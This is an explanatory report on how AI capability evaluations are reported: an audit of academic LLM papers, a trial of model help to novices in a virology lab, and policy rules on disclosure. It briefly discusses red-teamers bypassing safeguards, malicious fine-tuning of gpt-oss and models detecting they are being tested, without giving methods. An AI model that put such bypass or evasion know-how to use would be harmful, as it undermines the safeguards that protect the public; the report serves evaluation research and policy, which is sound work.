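Developers may have a better case for not committing to the exact results that would change their conclusions. They often weigh many kinds of evidence together, and Reed and colleagues accept that a fixed rule can be hard to write in advance. Reed and colleagues instead ask for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which developers could later revise if they explained why. OpenAI already uses indicative thresholds internally. Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues want it to explain how results on several tests would combine into a judgment of higher risk.

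## What academic papers disclose: an audit of 18,574 evaluations

A model report usually describes its developer's newest model. Academic researchers test models that other people built, often on a small budget, and a journal may publish their results a year later, by which time the tested model has several successors. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models in such papers are behind the best ones available, and how much of the configuration the papers report. The figures below come from their September 2026 revision, which gives somewhat smaller gaps than an earlier version.

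### How the audit worked

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and found 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 with "large language model" or a term such as GPT, Claude or Llama in the title. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The audit concentrates on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, though many papers were classified as "other". Full texts were available for only 4,766 papers, so the findings about methods sections come from about a quarter of the total.

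The main measure uses the most capable model that each paper tested:

gap = ECI(best model available at the time of the test) − ECI(best model tested)

Gringras and Salahshoor separate three reasons why a paper's result may understate what AI could do at the time:

- Older model. The researchers tested a model that newer ones had already overtaken.
- Lower-tier sibling. Developers often sell a stronger and a weaker model side by side, and the researchers tested the weaker one. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, for example, and Opus was clearly more capable.
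- Unreported configuration. The paper leaves out settings such as whether the model could use tools.

The first two contribute to the gap in ECI points. The audit can only count how often the third occurs, because nobody can work out how an unreported setting affected a score.

### A gap of about ten months

Among the 12,668 papers for which the audit could calculate a gap, the median was 10.45 ECI points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months behind. The gap varied widely, and 17% of the papers tested the best model available.

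The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, because the models in papers improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best models. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite a preprint by Bin Tareaf and colleagues that covered 11,628 medical records, measured the lag in time rather than ECI points, and found that it was widening too.

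Cost is a plausible reason, since a top reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a weaker model from the same company. The audit doesn't estimate how much of the gap cost explains.

The figure for lower-tier siblings is much less reliable. Among 4,014 papers whose authors could have used a stronger sibling, the median distance to that sibling was 12.63 points. The audit counted only siblings that had higher ECI scores and were released within 90 days of the tested model, so the median could not have been negative. Of these papers, 2,588 involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the audit's records are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the window. With that date, the median falls to 8.54 points.

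### The problem of missing dates

Calculating a gap requires the test date, which only 18.4% of the full texts give. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
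| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption (746 papers with a stated date) | 3.52 |

The gap is 3.52 points in the 746 papers that state their test dates, only a third of the headline figure. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to choose a recent model. Alternatively, the 180-day assumption may be too short, so that the audit compares many papers with models released after their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor could distinguish these explanations by applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers. If their gap rose to about 10 points, the headline gap would mostly be due to wrong test dates.

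The first row is probably the most useful to someone reading a paper. If no time passes between test and publication, the gap is the distance from the best model on the day of publication, and publication dates are known. The few papers that state their test dates keep those dates in this row. A reader who takes a new paper as evidence about the best current models is therefore typically off by about 15 points, regardless of what the researchers could have done when they ran the test.

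Vague model names cause a similar problem. The audit treats a plain mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo, even in recent papers. It counts 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 as testing GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 207 of them name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest name only "ChatGPT", which by then usually ran on a newer model. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead assigned the model by date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

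### Settings that papers leave out

| Detail | Full texts that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on (for models with a reasoning mode) | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Scaffold | About 9% |
| Tool use (for models that can use tools) | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.18% |

The last figure has improved, from 0.60% of papers published in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026, but the standard is demanding. The settings include whether several AI agents worked together, which few researchers would think to mention if they had only sent a list of exam questions to a single model. Readers can often guess correctly in such cases. They can often guess some of the missing information about tools too, but a chat product may search the web without being asked, so a study that used one should report whether search was on.

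The reasoning setting is harder to guess because defaults differ between products, and it can change scores substantially. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the effort setting. If a paper tests such a model without reporting the setting, readers can't tell where its score falls in the model's range.

Abstracts disclose even less. Only 2.2% of abstracts about reasoning models state whether reasoning was on, and many people read only the abstract.

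### Conclusions about "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested. In their composite example, a study tests GPT-4o mini on written medical cases, without reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis.

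DeepSeek's raw count was lower, about 42%. Comparison with human coding showed that it recognised about 75% of the abstracts with general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If *T* is the true share, the raw count should be 0.75*T* + 0.05(1 − *T*), and solving for *T* gives

*T* = (0.42 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) ≈ 0.53

The audit uses a more elaborate version of this correction, which gives a 95% interval of 47% to 58%. This interval doesn't include all the uncertainty, because the estimate depends on which human coder's labels are the standard. It would be 50.2% with one coder's labels and 58.6% with the other's.

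The odds of a general conclusion rose by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication, which would raise a share of 50% to about 55% in one year. The share also rose in the smaller human-coded sample, from 42.4% in 2022–2024 to 59.9% in 2025–2026.

A paper that tests ten of the best models from five companies has some basis for a general conclusion about AI, while one that tests a single cheap model has very little. The audit counts both the same way, so the 52.5% figure doesn't measure what share of abstracts overgeneralize.

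### One language model as the coder

The audit used DeepSeek to choose the papers and code them. To check this, the two authors coded a sample by hand and compared results using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some kappa values fell below the minimums the authors had set in advance.

Even the two human coders often disagreed about which model was a paper's main one, with a kappa of 0.681 against a required minimum of 0.80. Under their plan, the researchers should have stopped and revised the coding scheme. They continued because the check they ran gave 0.896, but that check measured agreement on an easier question, whether the paper named any tested model. They later replaced the coders' judgement with a fixed rule that selected the highest-scoring model listed, and did not repeat the human check.

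Agreement between DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.7 on which papers belonged in the audit was also low (kappa = 0.412). Using a different model as the coder could have made the total much higher or lower than 18,574.

These problems, which Gringras and Salahshoor disclose, seem to affect the size of the gap more than whether it exists. In the hand-coded sample, the median gap was 12.63 points using the main model that people agreed on and 9.75 using the one picked by the fixed rule. The gap also remains, and still widens over time, on two other scales of model ability. Readers can reasonably trust that papers lag and that the lag is growing, but not that the 10.45 figure is precise.

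### Negative findings and old models

The audit found no evidence that papers reporting AI failures tend to use older models. The models in papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the best model than those in papers with positive conclusions, with an interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Readers therefore cannot dismiss negative papers as a group for using worse models.

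The same lag still does more damage to a negative finding, since a newer model may succeed where the old one failed.

The gap between the tested model and the best one also doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is wrong. A hospital that uses GPT-4o mini needs a study of GPT-4o mini, and a newer model may fail in the same way as the old one. Only testing the newer model would show whether it does, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies.

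### The best medical journals

Ko and colleagues (2025) checked 159 medical papers on language models against the MI-CLEAR-LLM reporting checklist. The papers appeared between November 2022 and June 2024 in journals from the top tenth of their fields. According to Gringras and Salahshoor's summary, 96.9% of the papers gave the model version, 50.9% the date of the queries and 49.1% the exact prompt. Only 15.1% covered randomness in the model's answers, and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access.

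Half of these papers gave a test date, compared with 18.4% in the larger audit. Subject explains part of the difference, since 28% of the larger audit's medical papers gave one. Better journals may explain much of the rest, though DeepSeek had strict instructions about what counted as a test date and may have missed some. Papers in leading journals reported on web access about as rarely as papers in the larger audit reported on tool use (5.6%), so stricter journals do not seem to have improved reporting on tools.

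The 96.9% is also less reassuring than it looks, because a version such as "GPT-4" can cover several snapshots.

Medicine needed a new checklist partly because language models can answer the same question differently each time. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a paper on radiology research, points out that older guidelines for medical AI don't fully reflect this. If a paper's results come from one run per question and it doesn't say so, readers can't tell how much of a small difference between models is due to chance.

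### From 80.8% to 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified

To illustrate how omissions could add up, Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects. They start with Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, which scored 80.8%, and apply nine downgrades. Each leaves a fraction *g* of the previous score:

final score = 80.8% × *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*₉ ≈ 9.9%

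This would mean a typical low-effort study could miss almost nine-tenths of what the best system can do. The evidence for the individual steps is much too weak to justify such precise figures.

| Downgrade | Score afterwards | What the evidence compares |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 72.5% | Opus 4.6 with reasoning and Opus 4 without |
| Lower-tier model | 63.7% | Opus 4 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
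| Weaker scaffold | 33.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds |
| No tools | 23.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in the same scaffold |
| Five others, including a plainer prompt and a smaller budget | 9.9% | Estimates, mostly from other models or other benchmarks |

Only the first three steps use scores measured on the benchmark for the change in question, and all three also switch to an older model. The drop from 80.8% to 72.5% is meant to show the effect of turning reasoning off, but replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4 must account for some of it. The scaffold step, the largest, has the same problem. The tools step uses the difference between an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model as a stand-in for removing tools, though neither model lost its tools.

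This leads to double counting. The list has separate steps for an older version and for another company's model, although earlier steps already made such changes. Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the downgrades are independent. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they aren't, since a model given more time to reason may need less help from its scaffold. They present the 9.9% as an illustration rather than a measurement, and it shouldn't be cited as the loss from poor elicitation.

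The paper's background section similarly overstates the evidence. It cites METR's 2024 experiment for the claim that differences in elicitation "dwarf" those between successive models, but the largest gain in that experiment was about as big as the gain from a new generation of model.

A sound version of the example would keep the same model and change one setting at a time. *Frontier Lag* praises a coding benchmark that lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning as separate entries. Starace's comparison of scaffolds also kept each model fixed.

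### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist for papers that test existing models on practical tasks. The three items in bold are the core.

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Model | **1. Exact model identifier**; 2. provider and means of access; 3. dates of the test |
| Tier and comparison | 4. Tier of the model and why the researchers chose it; **5. declared capability frame**; 6. comparison group |
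| Configuration | **7. Whether reasoning was on**; 8. reasoning effort; 9. tools and retrieval; 10. scaffold; 11. prompting strategy |
| Interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

The capability frame is the kind of AI a paper makes claims about, which may be the best AI available, products in ordinary use, or one tier of model. The frame has to fit the model tested. A study of gpt-5.4-mini could meet this item with a claim about a product in ordinary use, but not with one about the best AI available.

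A paper can report the core items in about two sentences, such as "We tested gpt-5.4-mini with reasoning off. Our conclusions apply to low-cost models of this kind and may not hold for the best models available." Similar sentences in the composite medical study would have made the headline about AI in general much harder to write, but readers still would not have known whether the model could search the web.

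Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that lack the core items without sending them for review, but they have published two versions of this rule and not yet reconciled them. The audit requires items 1, 5 and 7, while the checklist's specification requires only items 1 (the identifier) and 3 (the date). The date seems more useful than the frame for judging transfer, because a reader who knows the exact model and the date can look up how the model compared with others at the time, but can't recover a missing date from the frame.

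Compared with the six details in the first section, the checklist covers version, date, scaffold and tools well. It partly covers the compute budget by asking for reasoning effort and the number of runs. It asks for the prompting strategy but not for how hard the researchers searched for a good one. None of the 13 titles mentions safeguards or fine-tuning, which STREAM covers. That may matter little for a study of legal questions, but it would be a serious gap in a study of hacking or biological weapons.

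The audit lists six examples of good reporting, including a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) of whether GPT-4 helps doctors make treatment decisions. The paper states the model and the test period (November 2023 to April 2024) and compares doctors who had GPT-4 with doctors who did not, so readers can still interpret the result after newer models have replaced GPT-4.

### A dangerous-capability study: novices in a biology laboratory

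Even a well-reported study of the newest models goes out of date as newer models are released. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

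The participants attempted five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or technical help. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
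| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its main outcome provides very little information. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result does not show that the models failed to help.

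Other analyses suggest a modest benefit. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The combined analysis suggests that a benefit much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely for these models and users, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned test with the same result.

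Hong and colleagues report much of what a reader needs to judge transfer:

| Detail | The trial |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Model families such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3; GPT-5 from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August |
| Elicitation effort | Four hours of general training in using language models; participants wrote their own prompts |
| Scaffold and tools | Access through a browser, alongside ordinary websites |
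| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off |
| Fine-tuning | General models from three developers; no specialised biology models |
| Compute budget | From almost no tokens to 1.4 million per person over eight weeks; unlimited attempts |

Participants could switch freely between models, and GPT-5 was available for only the last 12 sessions, so the result reflects a mixture of models and can't be attributed to any one of them. Even with the classifiers off, the models may have refused some requests. To apply the findings to someone with a helpful-only model, a reader would need to know how often the models refused.

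Elicitation is the most unusual detail because the participants did it themselves. That suits a study of what novices can do, but it makes the results a poor guide to what the models could do for an expert. About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Even the heaviest user used about a seventieth of the tokens that UK AISI allows for one attempt at The Last Ones. But heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, so more tokens alone might not have helped.

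This trial had almost no lag by the audit's measure when it took place, because participants had the newest models from three leading developers. Its title and abstract also limit the finding to "mid-2025" models, which many of the audited papers fail to do. But Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, six months after the last session. At 12.5 ECI points a year, the best models had gained about six points in those six months.

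Better models, added tools and more practised users would each probably increase the benefit. The estimate of 1.42 is therefore at most a rough lower bound for later systems, and a weak one, because its interval includes the possibility of no benefit. It isn't an upper bound, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, which is what OpenAI tried to produce for gpt-oss.

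The recorded errors help a little in judging which obstacles might disappear. In the assembly task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, which a better model or a specialised tool could fix. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. Yet the clearest benefit came in cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on hands-on skill, so models may be able to help with manual work as well as supply knowledge.

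At the time of the trial, leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, but 95% of the people with access to them still failed to complete the core tasks. A higher score from a newer model would therefore be a reason to repeat the trial, but wouldn't show by itself that novices could now succeed.

If completion rates stayed this low, a repeat with the same main outcome would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. A smaller trial would probably be enough if the main outcome were progress through the steps, because people who never finish a task would still provide information.

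## What reporting rules ask for, and what may be withheld

Nearly all the developers and researchers in the previous sections decided for themselves how much of a test's configuration to report. Since 2025, governments and evaluators have written several documents about what such reports should contain. Of the five compared here, only the EU's code of practice has a law behind it, and most of the detail it requires goes to a regulator rather than the public.

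### Five documents and the six details

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission in 2025. It sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models.

NIST took comments on its AI 800-2, the draft guidance on benchmark tests mentioned in the first section, until 31 March 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its *Best Practice* guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests. That guidance links to the draft rather than a final version, so AI 800-2 was apparently still a draft then.

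The Canadian document, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is a blog post from ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test other organisations' models. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and the last column of the table follows its published account of how it applies the standard.

In the table, "general" means that the detail falls under a broader request, such as one for the test's settings.

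| Detail | EU Code | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Canadian post | International Network | AEF-1 (SecureBio's practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Versions on the market; scores across versions | General | Version | Version and provider | Configuration and period of access |
| Elicitation effort | How the developer elicited performance | Prompt settings | Prompts, unless they could help an attacker | Each round of changes and its effect | General |
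| Scaffold and tools | Part of elicitation | General | General | Agents out of scope | Scaffolds and tools |
| Safeguards | Risks with safeguards and under full elicitation | General | General | On or off; attempts to bypass them | Part of the configuration |
| Fine-tuning | Part of elicitation | General | General | Not named | Part of the configuration |
| Compute budget | Part of elicitation | Trials per question | Whether the test concerns one attempt or many | Reasoning effort; number of trials | General |
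| Who receives it | EU AI Office; a summary for the public | Readers of the evaluation | The public by default; trusted bodies for sensitive details | Partly readers, partly the evaluator's own files | The public |
| Binding? | On developers that sign | No | No | No | On evaluators that adopt it |

None of the five documents mentions a token limit. A careful evaluator would report it under "settings" or "elicitation", but a hurried one could omit it and still comply with most of the documents.

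### What the EU regulator sees

In the Code, a "Model Report" is a document that a developer files with the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It can differ a great deal from the model report or system card that the developer publishes.

The filed report must contain all evaluation results that matter for understanding the model's risks. The developer must explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited performance, and how scores compare across versions and settings. It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An appendix requires state-of-the-art elicitation and lists methods for it, including scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompting and extra compute at test time. The International Network notes that the same appendix requires external validity, meaning that results should hold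 outside the test conditions. This comes close to requiring that findings transfer.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A developer has to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summary can describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. If the developer of model M from the first section had run the invented study under the Code, the AI Office could learn that M was given 4,000 tokens and no tools, while the public might read only that M showed limited hacking ability.

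A regulator who has those details can demand a better test, which may protect the public more than a well-written footnote would. But a researcher citing the 20% still couldn't tell whether it applies to M with tools.

Signing the Code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. A developer that doesn't sign must still evaluate its most capable models under the AI Act and must show in another way that it complies.

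### Recording a detail and publishing it

The International Network's guidance distinguishes, though not always consistently, between what evaluators should report and what they should record. They should report the reasoning effort, the statistical uncertainty and any sign that the model detected it was being tested. They should "document" the safeguards and the provider, and "record" the model version with the logs. An evaluator could publish a score with a confidence interval and the reasoning effort, keep the safeguards, provider and model version in its logs, and claim to have followed the guidance.

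Its writers probably did not intend that. The guidance justifies documentation partly by saying that it lets others judge whether a test was fair, which they can do only if they see the documentation. UK AISI also reports that the Network's members agree that evaluators should communicate their methods, choices and justifications in their reports. The members have not yet settled exactly what to share and what to withhold.

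One of the Network's recommendations shows why a private record isn't enough. Evaluators should divide a test into tasks for tuning prompts and settings (typically 70% to 80%) and tasks for the final score (20% to 30%), and document the split. With the invented study's 50 tasks, the final score would rest on 10 to 15 of them. A score of 40% on 15 tasks has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so a reader who assumed that the score came from all 50 would trust it far too much. (The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb.)

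The NIST draft encourages more publication, judging by Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). One of the draft's practices is to share evaluation details, including results for individual questions, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts could make up for many omissions in a report, because readers could sort M's 40 failures by cause themselves.

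The Princeton researchers support this and also want NIST to require repeated runs of each task. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that, of two models with the same accuracy, one can fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails unpredictably. A company can avoid giving the first model the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second.

ISED's post addresses a different gap by recommending that evaluators state which context of use their results apply to, such as a typical user who asks once or an attacker who rephrases a request hundreds of times. This is close to asking evaluators how far their findings transfer. Staufer and colleagues found no report that stated what would make its findings out of date, so routinely naming the context would be an improvement. The post also recommends disclosing conflicts of interest, and it expects more disclosure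 for riskier systems, so a test of virology skills needs more than a test of a homework helper.

### A NIST template that stops at the weights

A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), proposes a template for the documents that developers publish with their models and datasets. The template is also voluntary, and NIST intends to submit it to the international standards process.

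For a model, the template requires only enough information to tell whether a given model is the one described. The evaluation section is optional. A more detailed default version recommends including it, along with a version identifier for models that outsiders can use. None of its evaluation fields covers the scaffold, the elicitation effort or the token limit, and information about outside evaluations is optional.

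The template also defines a model as its architecture and weights, which excludes classifiers that screen requests and answers. On that definition, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature, and that NIST found no principled way to include some surrounding components and exclude others. This definition is understandable for a standard that has to cover every kind of AI, but for capability findings about large language models, it leaves out at least two of the six details, scaffold and safeguards.

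Under the draft, anyone can write a "profile", an extension that adds fields to the template or makes optional ones compulsory. A profile for capability evaluations could require all six details and would probably fit on one page.

### Trusted networks or the public

The sharpest disagreement about withholding concerns biology. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are large AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety evaluations sorts information into three tiers:

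- Public: the research question, the models tested, the methods at a high level, an example question, the main findings and the limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers: in-depth methods, detailed analysis, full descriptions of the feared attack, and "model enhancements", which include scaffolding and fine-tuning.
- Private: specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets.

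This puts much of the configuration out of the public's reach. The best argument for withholding it is that publication can't be undone. If a developer finds that a certain scaffold makes its model much better at troubleshooting virus experiments, describing the scaffold also tells others how to get the same improvement. Even reporting that such gains exist can draw attention to a danger that few people had considered. A developer that withholds a detail can publish it later, and in the meantime government experts and other developers can still check the work. On this view, the scientific value lost by withholding a detail unnecessarily is small compared with the enormous harm that a mistaken disclosure could do.

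McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard makes disclosure the default and excuses a sensitive omission only if an independent party vouches for it. The best argument for this is that the developer has an interest in the result. A company might report that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon because the model is safe or because the test was weak, and readers can only tell which from the details. If the company alone decides which details are too dangerous to share, outsiders can't tell whether it withheld them out of caution or to avoid embarrassment.

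The two positions are closer than this suggests. The Frontier Model Forum says in a footnote that many experts wanted model enhancements to be public, but that there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the first tier. It adds that publishing the number of hours spent on them, or general principles such as tool use, may be appropriate. It also wants full public reporting of methods for tests that use public benchmarks. That seems to conflict with keeping enhancements in the second tier, since a developer can run a public benchmark with a secret scaffold.

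The main difference between the Forum's tiers and STREAM is how they treat omitted details. Under the Forum's tiers, a public report without scaffold details is normal, and readers can't tell whether anyone outside the company has seen them. Under STREAM, the same report loses marks unless an independent party vouches for the missing details. STREAM's approach is better for readers, and it adds little security risk if the independent party is trustworthy.

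The Forum also reports that some experts argue for more openness whenever a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, which would help considerably in judging transfer. Readers most need an account of the elicitation in these cases. Publishing one is also likely to do the least harm, because a scaffold that didn't make the model dangerous is of little use to an attacker. But OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, which didn't bring gpt-oss to the company's High level in biology, might succeed on a stronger model. The argument therefore supports publishing tools, limits and effort more than it supports publishing training data.

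Letting disclosure depend on the result can also reveal the result. If a developer always publishes its list of tools when a model fails a test, and then leaves the list out of one report, attackers may guess that the model passed. Publishing a fixed set of details whatever the outcome would avoid this.

### Which details are actually sensitive

Each of the six details contains something that a developer can publish safely, and most also contain something it might reasonably hold back.

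| Detail | Little reason to withhold | Better reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Identifier, access route, dates of the runs | The name of an unreleased model with a serious unfixed weakness |
| Elicitation effort | Hours, number of variants tried, gain from each round | Prompts that work on dangerous tasks |
| Scaffold and tools | List of tools, internet access, memory handling | Code specialised for a dangerous task |
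| Safeguards | Which were on, how often the model refused | Working methods of getting past them |
| Fine-tuning | Whether it took place, its aim, the compute used | Training data and exact settings |
| Compute budget | Token limit, attempts, stopping rule | Hardly anything |

To judge whether a finding transfers, a reader needs the items in the middle column, which are mostly numbers, names and yes-or-no answers. The items in the right-hand column matter mainly to someone who wants to repeat the test. Strict limits on publishing dangerous information therefore still allow enough reporting to judge most transfers.

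Publishing a token limit probably gives an attacker little extra help in deciding how many tokens to use. UK AISI has published such figures for hacking, and an attacker who didn't know them could find out by letting the model run for longer.

In one situation, there is a safety reason to withhold the model version. The Frontier Model Forum wants reports to name the tested models, especially those already on the market, so that outside experts can help fix any problem. But in the same brief, it advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. This exception hardly affects a developer's own model report, which has the model's name in the title. It could affect an outside study that compares several models and calls the worst one "Model C". Readers could not apply that result to any particular model, but the study could still be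 useful as a warning, and its authors could add the name once the developer had fixed the weakness. The Forum suggests releasing details of vulnerabilities after a fix or after a set period, such as 12 months.

ISED's post sensibly advises evaluators to keep successful methods of attacking safeguards out of public reports and send them to the developer or a government institute, but still describe the set-up publicly at a high level. For example, a report could state that testers tried to bypass the safeguards for two weeks and succeeded on 12 of 40 requests, without including any of the prompts.

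Its other two reasons for withholding, dangerous content in the test questions and the risk that later models will train on them, don't apply to the configuration.

Commercial value is a separate reason to withhold details. SecureBio redacts protected intellectual property from its reports, and the EU Code lets developers do the same in their public summaries. A company may have spent months on a scaffold that competitors would like to copy. This can justify keeping the code secret, but it doesn't justify withholding the fact that the scaffold could browse the web.

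### When a third party vouches for the details

When judging the details takes expertise, a statement from an independent evaluator can be more useful than the details. Few readers could look at 30 prompts about virology and tell whether a specialist would have found better ones, but an evaluator such as SecureBio could, without showing the prompts to anyone else. The Frontier Model Forum also presents third-party assessment as a way to confirm developers' claims in a separate report, so both sides of the dispute accept the method to some extent.

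Most statements of this kind give only a verdict, but judging whether a finding transfers often requires a specific value. A reader would learn nothing about M with a million tokens from "We reviewed the methods and consider the elicitation adequate." The verdict can also become outdated, because elicitation that was adequate in 2025 may look weak two years later, and a reader can't judge that without knowing what the testers did.

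How much a third party can vouch for depends largely on what it saw. For example, METR couldn't vouch for the biology thresholds behind OpenAI's gpt-oss study because OpenAI didn't share them.

Control over the wording also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic both had a say in METR's published accounts of its work with them. Under SecureBio's stricter rules, a developer can point out confidential business information before publication but cannot remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, whether it received funding, and whether its access to the model was sufficient. It never accepts funding that depends on the outcome.

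A statement would be much more useful for transfer if it gave ranges for whatever the developer withheld. For example, it could say, "We saw all prompts and logs. The model had between one and ten million tokens per task and could run code but not browse. The last round of tuning added less than two points. The redactions cover only the prompts and do not affect our conclusions." A reader could use this to work out the direction of most transfers, and it reveals nothing that would help an attacker.

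### Have the rules changed practice?

There is no direct evidence that any of these documents has changed what developers or researchers publish, and most are too new for such evidence. According to UK AISI, the Network's guidance is the first best-practice document its members have completed. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

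The trends researchers have measured don't settle the matter. Academic papers report their settings a little more fully than they did in 2023, but VERSIO-AI can't be the cause, because Gringras and Salahshoor proposed it in the same audit that found the improvement. Complete documentation of scores is still so rare that EvalEval, the project behind the *Evaluation Cards* database, advises developers that even modest disclosure stands out. The review of model reports by Simula's CAISS found that Anthropic, a signatory of the EU Code, had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

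The three model reports that Reed and colleagues graded came out before the EU duties applied. Researchers could fairly cheaply grade the same companies' 2026 reports on the same criteria, and do the same for Meta, which didn't sign the Code. If the signatories' reports had improved much more than Meta's, the Code would be a plausible cause. But STREAM, the standard used for the grading, also came out in August 2025, so its effect would be hard to separate from the Code's. The study would also miss any improvement in the reports that developers file with the AI Office, which outsiders can't read.
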